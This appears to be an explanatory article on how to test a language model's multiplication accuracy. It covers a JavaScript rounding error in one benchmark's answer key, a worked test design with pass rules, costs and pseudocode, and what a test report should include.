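Everything so far assumes that the tester knows the right answers. In May 2025, Anand's *LLM Mental Math* reported that no model could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. The correct answer is

121,932,631,112,635,269.

The test's software had the wrong answer for the product above because JavaScript, the language it used, stores ordinary numbers with 53 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992. Above that it skips some, and the gaps double each time the numbers double. The product lies between 2⁵⁶ and 2⁵⁷, where JavaScript can store only multiples of 16, so it stores the nearest one, which ends in 264. When it displays the number, it prints just enough digits to distinguish it from its neighbours and fills the last place with a zero, giving 121932631112635260. A model that gave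 the correct answer, ending in 269, would not have matched either the stored number or the displayed one.

The fault was hard to notice because the result looked plausible. Anand's *are llms any good at mental math* reports average accuracy of 96%, 86%, 66%, 58%, 24%, 10% and 0% on the seven problems, and a final drop from 10% to 0% seems to fit that trend. But the operands end in 1 and 9, so the answer must end in 9, and checking the last digit would have been enough to show that the key was wrong.

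Anand corrected the answer key in June 2026 but didn't rerun the older models. Some of them may have answered correctly, and anyone who kept their replies could mark them again without rerunning the models. No model was marked correct on the problem in 2025 and several were in 2026, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the corrected key. In Anand's prompt test, scores were near zero for all wordings at 8 to 10 digits. Those scores are also suspect until somebody recomputes the answers exactly.

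The tester can fix this in JavaScript by putting an n after each whole number. This makes it a BigInt, which has no such limit, so 987654321n * 123456789n gives the exact answer. The tester also has to keep the model's reply as text or convert it to an exact whole number. If the program stores both the reply and the key as ordinary JavaScript numbers, it can round a wrong reply to the same value as the key. It would then accept any reply ending in 257 to 271, as long as the earlier digits are right.

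## A complete test, worked from question to report

Suppose a company wants a language model to check large figures in a system where it can't use a calculator. The supplier claims the model multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly at least 95% of the time if it can write out its working. Anyone with API access and a few hundred dollars can test this claim.

### The claim and the pass rule

The tester first has to fill in what the claim leaves out. The claim should name a dated version of the model, as Sato did with GPT-5.2-2025-12-11, because the provider won't quietly replace it. It should also give the reasoning effort, state that the request lists no tools, and describe the problems, which here are random pairs of eight-digit numbers typed without commas.

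The tester also has to decide whether to estimate the model's accuracy on only the problems in the test or on all problems like them. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The supplier's claim is about generalized accuracy, because the company will send the model new numbers.

With 400 problems, it might seem natural to pass the model if it gets 380 right, which is exactly 95%. But a model whose true accuracy is only 94% would pass that test almost a quarter of the time. A stricter rule uses the exact 95% interval. The model passes if the whole interval is at or above 95%, fails if the whole interval is below 95%, and is undecided otherwise. For 400 problems, that works out as follows:

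| Right answers out of 400 | Verdict |
|---:|---|
| 389 or more | Pass |
| 371 to 388 | Undecided |
| 370 or fewer | Fail |

A model that is exactly 95% accurate now has less than a 2% chance of passing. But the result for a somewhat better model is often undecided. A 97% accurate model passes only 46% of the time, and a 98% accurate model passes 89% of the time.

The tester should write down this rule before sending any problems. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends registering the whole plan in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The tester can still change the plan, but has to record each change and the reason for it. For an arithmetic test, the tester should also fix the random seed at this stage, because someone who could choose it later might try several and report the best result. Publishing a cryptographic hash of a long random seed commits the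 tester to it without revealing the problems.

### Six sizes and three conditions

A test of only eight-digit numbers would be enough to check the supplier's claim, but the company probably also wants to know where the model starts to fail. The full design therefore has six strata, in which both numbers have 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 digits. Each stratum has 400 different problems. The model attempts 50 of these ten times each and the other 350 once, which makes 850 attempts per stratum and 5,100 in all.

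The tester runs the same problems under three conditions: direct answers, written working without tools, and written working with a calculator. That brings the total to 15,300 attempts. Because the problems are the same each time, the tester can easily see which ones the model gets right only when it can write out its working.

Each stratum's accuracy is the share of its 400 problems that the model gets right on the first attempt. The usual margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way if the model gets half of them right, and about 2 points if it gets 95% right.

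The repeats use more than half the budget. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests from ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several attempts per question, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the answers vary. In arithmetic, new problems reduce uncertainty more than repeats do. Using a different problem for each of the 850 attempts would shrink the margin of error at 95% accuracy from 2.1 points to 1.5. The repeats are there to show whether the model keeps failing on the same problems or makes errors at random. A tester who doesn't need to know that can leave them out and make 2,400 attempts per condition.

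This design produces 18 verdicts, one for each combination of stratum and condition. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 95% in all of them, and the results were independent, there would be about a 29% chance of at least one passing by luck. The plan should therefore name one verdict in advance as the test of the claim, in this case the one for eight-digit numbers with written working and no tools. The other 17 are useful background, but a surprising result among them needs a new test.

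### Estimating the cost

Providers charge for each token a model reads or writes, and usually charge more for those it writes. For direct answers, the tester can work out the number of tokens from the number of digits. Using Anthropic's token-counting service, Bie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 uses one token for every three digits, rounded up. The product of two 20-digit numbers has up to 40 digits, so it takes up to 14 tokens in Claude Opus 4.1, or up to 40 in a model that uses one token per digit.

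Written working takes far more tokens. In Willison's eight-digit example, o1 used 2,357 tokens for 64 single-digit products, or about 37 per product. The six strata require 4, 16, 64, 144, 256 and 400 such products, an average of about 147. At o1's rate, an attempt would take roughly 5,400 tokens on average.

The table uses invented but plausible prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The token counts for the calculator condition come from Willison's GPT-5 run with Python.

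| Condition | Input tokens per attempt | Output tokens per attempt | Cost of 5,100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 60 | 30 | $2 |
| Written working | 60 | 5,400 | $276 |
| Calculator | 777 | 140 | $15 |

The total is about $293. The 20-digit stratum accounts for 45% of the cost of written working, so a tester with less money should drop the longest numbers first. If the provider charges 3 cents for each code interpreter session, opening a new session for every attempt would add $153. Defining a simple calculator function avoids that fee, but each attempt then takes at least two requests.

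The estimate for written working is rough, because it comes from one run of an old model. A pilot with ten problems per stratum will give better figures and show whether the marking program works and the output limit is high enough. At o1's rate, a 20-digit problem would take almost 15,000 tokens, so a limit of 16,000 would probably cut off many replies.

The pilot needs its own problems. The International Network suggests dividing a fixed set of questions into three parts: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Someone testing arithmetic doesn't have to divide a fixed set, because a second random seed can generate as many new problems as the pilot needs.

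### Running the test

The program can be short:

```
rng = random_generator(saved_seed)

for d in [2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20]:
    draw 400 different pairs (a, b) with rng,
        each number from 10^(d-1) to 10^d - 1
    for each pair:
        save id, d, a, b and a * b      # exact integers, saved as text
        attempts = 10 for the first 50 pairs, otherwise 1

jobs = every problem x condition x attempt
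shuffle jobs with rng

for each job:
    request = exact model version, prompt, reasoning effort,
              temperature, output limit, list of tools
    response = send(request)            # resend after network errors only
    log time, job, full request, full response

for each logged response:
    if it has a tool call and the condition forbids tools:
        stop and investigate
    answer = number on the last line after "ANSWER:"
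    remove separators and convert answer to an exact integer
    mark as right, wrong, refused or unfinished

for each condition and d:
    right = right answers among the 400 first attempts
    low, high = exact_interval(right, 400)
    if low >= 0.95: pass
    else if high < 0.95: fail
    else: undecided
```

The program shuffles the jobs in case the service changes during the test. If the program ran all the short problems on Monday and all the long ones on Tuesday, a fault on Tuesday would look like a weakness at long multiplication. The program saves the numbers as text because some software that reads log files rounds large integers, as JavaScript did in *LLM Mental Math*.

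In March 2024, anadim (2024) published a much simpler script on GitHub that gave six models 100 random multiplications at each length from 5 to 25 digits. It calculated the right answers exactly and set the temperature to 0, but it didn't save a seed, so nobody can recreate the same problems. It recorded the average relative error rather than the number of exact answers. The shaded band around each model's line in its chart is the standard deviation of the model's averages across all the lengths, though it looks like a margin of error. The band shows how much the error changes with length and would stay wide even with a million problems at each one. A commenter who reran the script left out one of the six models because OpenAI had deprecated it. Saving every full response lets other people check the marking even after a model becomes unavailable.

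Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, can send the questions, repeat them, mark the answers and keep a log. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the log records the model, the settings, token counts, and the input, output, correct answer and score for each question. By default, it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. To prove that no request listed a tool, a tester has to switch on `--log-model-api`, which saves every raw request and response.

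Inspect can also resume an interrupted test without rerunning the finished questions. If the questions have been shuffled, it needs a fixed ID for each one to match it to its earlier result, and the program above provides these IDs. Inspect's *Log Viewer* can show all attempts at a question side by side. In its example, the model gets a question wrong on one attempt because it writes a faulty function call. In the calculator condition, the tester would want to separate such errors from mistakes in copying the result.

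The tester should also read some of the replies, particularly the failures. With an open model, it is worth comparing the pilot's results with published scores, because hosting companies can run the same model differently. The International Network warns that some serve a degraded version, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

### An invented result

The figures in this example are invented. They show three of the six strata with written working and no tools.

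| Digits in each number | Right out of 400 | Accuracy | Exact 95% interval | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 8 | 392 | 98.0% | 96.1% to 99.1% | Pass |
| 12 | 384 | 96.0% | 93.6% to 97.7% | Undecided |
| 16 | 352 | 88.0% | 84.4% to 91.0% | Fail |

The supplier's claim about eight-digit numbers passes. The company can conclude that this version of the model, with these settings, gets at least 95% of such products right. That may still be too low. If the true accuracy is 98% and errors are independent, a document with 50 multiplications has only a 36% chance of being completely correct. The result also doesn't apply to direct answers. If the same model got none of the 400 eight-digit products right when answering directly, its accuracy would be below 1% in that condition, and the company would have to make sure nobody switched reasoning off to save money.

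For 12-digit numbers, the test supports neither a pass nor a fail. The model scored 96%, above the required 95%, but its true accuracy is probably between 93.6% and 97.7%. The company can report that range, and if it needs a verdict, it should plan a new test with new problems. If the true accuracy is 96%, that test would need about 3,500 problems to give the model an 80% chance of passing.

The model fails the 95% standard at 16 digits, but it would be wrong to report that it can't multiply 16-digit numbers, since it did so 352 times. Suppose 20 of the 48 failures were replies that reached the output limit. Under the plan, they count as failures. If the tester left them out, the score would be 352 out of 380, or 92.6%, and the verdict would change from fail to undecided. A supplier who saw the results first would have a reason to prefer leaving them out, so the tester has to set the counting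 rule in the plan before running the test.

The repeats help to explain the errors. Suppose the model tries each of the 50 repeated 12-digit problems ten times, gets 481 of the 500 attempts right, and gets 33 problems right every time. If every attempt had the same 96.2% chance of being right, about 34 problems would be right every time. The errors therefore look random rather than tied to particular problems, and the company could catch many of them by asking each question twice and checking any problem on which the answers differ.

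Now suppose that at 16 digits the model gets 440 of the 500 attempts right, but 38 problems are right all ten times and four are wrong all ten times. If every problem had an equal 88% chance of being answered correctly, only about 14 would be right all ten times, and any being wrong all ten times would be extremely unlikely. Some of these problems must therefore be much harder for the model than others. Asking again would be of little help on the four that always fail, especially if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The tester could look for a feature those four share, such as a long run of zeros, and then generate new problems with that feature to see whether the model fails on them too.

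### With a chat window and half an hour

Someone without API access can do a smaller test of a chatbot:

1. Choose one kind of problem, such as products of two eight-digit numbers, and decide what result would count as a failure.
2. Generate 20 random pairs and their products with Python or another program that uses exact integers. Most spreadsheets keep only 15 significant digits, so they would get many of the 16-digit answers wrong.
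3. Switch off code and web search if the chatbot allows it, and write down the date, the model's name and the settings.
4. Start a new chat for each problem, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and use the same wording every time.
5. Compare every digit of the final answer with the right one, and count all 20 attempts, including any that time out.

This takes about half an hour if each reply arrives within a minute.

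A test of 20 problems can show that the chatbot falls short of the 95% standard, but it can't show that the chatbot meets it. If the chatbot gets four or more wrong, the exact interval lies entirely below 95%. If it gets none wrong, the interval extends down to 83%, and it would need 72 right answers in a row to raise the lower end to 95%. Even so, 20 right answers out of 20 are good evidence that the chatbot usually gets such products right.

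The small test also can't support a claim about the model alone unless the tester could switch the tools off. Otherwise, the result describes the product, and a fair report would be "on this date, with these settings, the chatbot got 20 out of 20 random eight-digit products right". The test can't show how consistent the chatbot is on any one problem, because the tester asks each problem only once. It is also too small to distinguish two good chatbots, since a difference between 20 and 18 right answers could easily be chance.

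### What to report

Many published tests of language models leave out basic facts about how the test was run. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models, mostly through their abstracts. Among the papers whose full text they could read, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, and among those on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. About half of the papers with readable full text were in medicine, so the first two figures may not hold for arithmetic tests. The same omissions would still make an arithmetic score hard to interpret.

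Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three most important items are the exact model version, whether the reasoning mode was on, and whether the paper's claims match the class of model tested, so that a test of a cheap model isn't presented as evidence about the best ones. A separate specification for the checklist sets a different minimum of the model version and the date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. The report of an arithmetic test needs all four items, which fit in a few lines.

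Other standards overlap with this list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) introduced a draft guide to setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. The International Network builds on that draft, adding that testers should keep full logs and report a measure of uncertainty with every score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, also asks for the exact model version. These standards cover many kinds of test, so they don't include details such as how many digits the numbers have or whether the numbers contain commas.

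A report on an arithmetic test should include:

- the claim, the pass rule, and the date on which the tester fixed them
- the model's exact version, the provider, and the first and last dates of the test
- the reasoning effort, temperature and output limit
- the tools listed in the requests, and the number of tool calls in the log
- the full prompt, how it wrote the numbers, and how many other prompts the tester tried
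- how the program drew the problems, how many there were in each stratum, and the seed
- the number of attempts at each problem, and which of them count towards accuracy
- the marking rule, and how the tester checked the answer key
- the number of right, wrong, refused and unfinished replies in each stratum, with an interval for accuracy
- any changes to the plan
- where readers can find the code and the full responses

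Unsurprisingly, none of the tests in the table meets the whole list, since most published arithmetic tests weren't designed to test a supplier's claim. Bolton and colleagues, for example, studied the kinds of error small models make. They published their code and fixed the decoding, but gave no intervals for accuracy because they weren't trying to certify a model. The table shows what each test would need before someone could use it for that purpose.

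| Test | Problems | Attempts at each | Error bars on accuracy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bie and colleagues | 100 random sums per length, 1 to 100 digits | 1 | Shown for GPT-5 | Reasoning effort not given |
| Bolton and colleagues | All products up to 2 × 2 digits, random samples above | 1 | None | Direct answers only |
| Sato | Every product, smallest first, until an error | 1 | Not applicable | No error rate for larger numbers |
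| *LLM Mental Math* | 7 chosen products | 5 | None | Problems not random |
| anadim | 100 random products per length, 5 to 25 digits | 1 | None; the band shows something else | No seed or count of exact answers |
| Humanity's First Exam | 136 families of four prompts | 4 | Yes, by family | Questions chosen because models had failed them |
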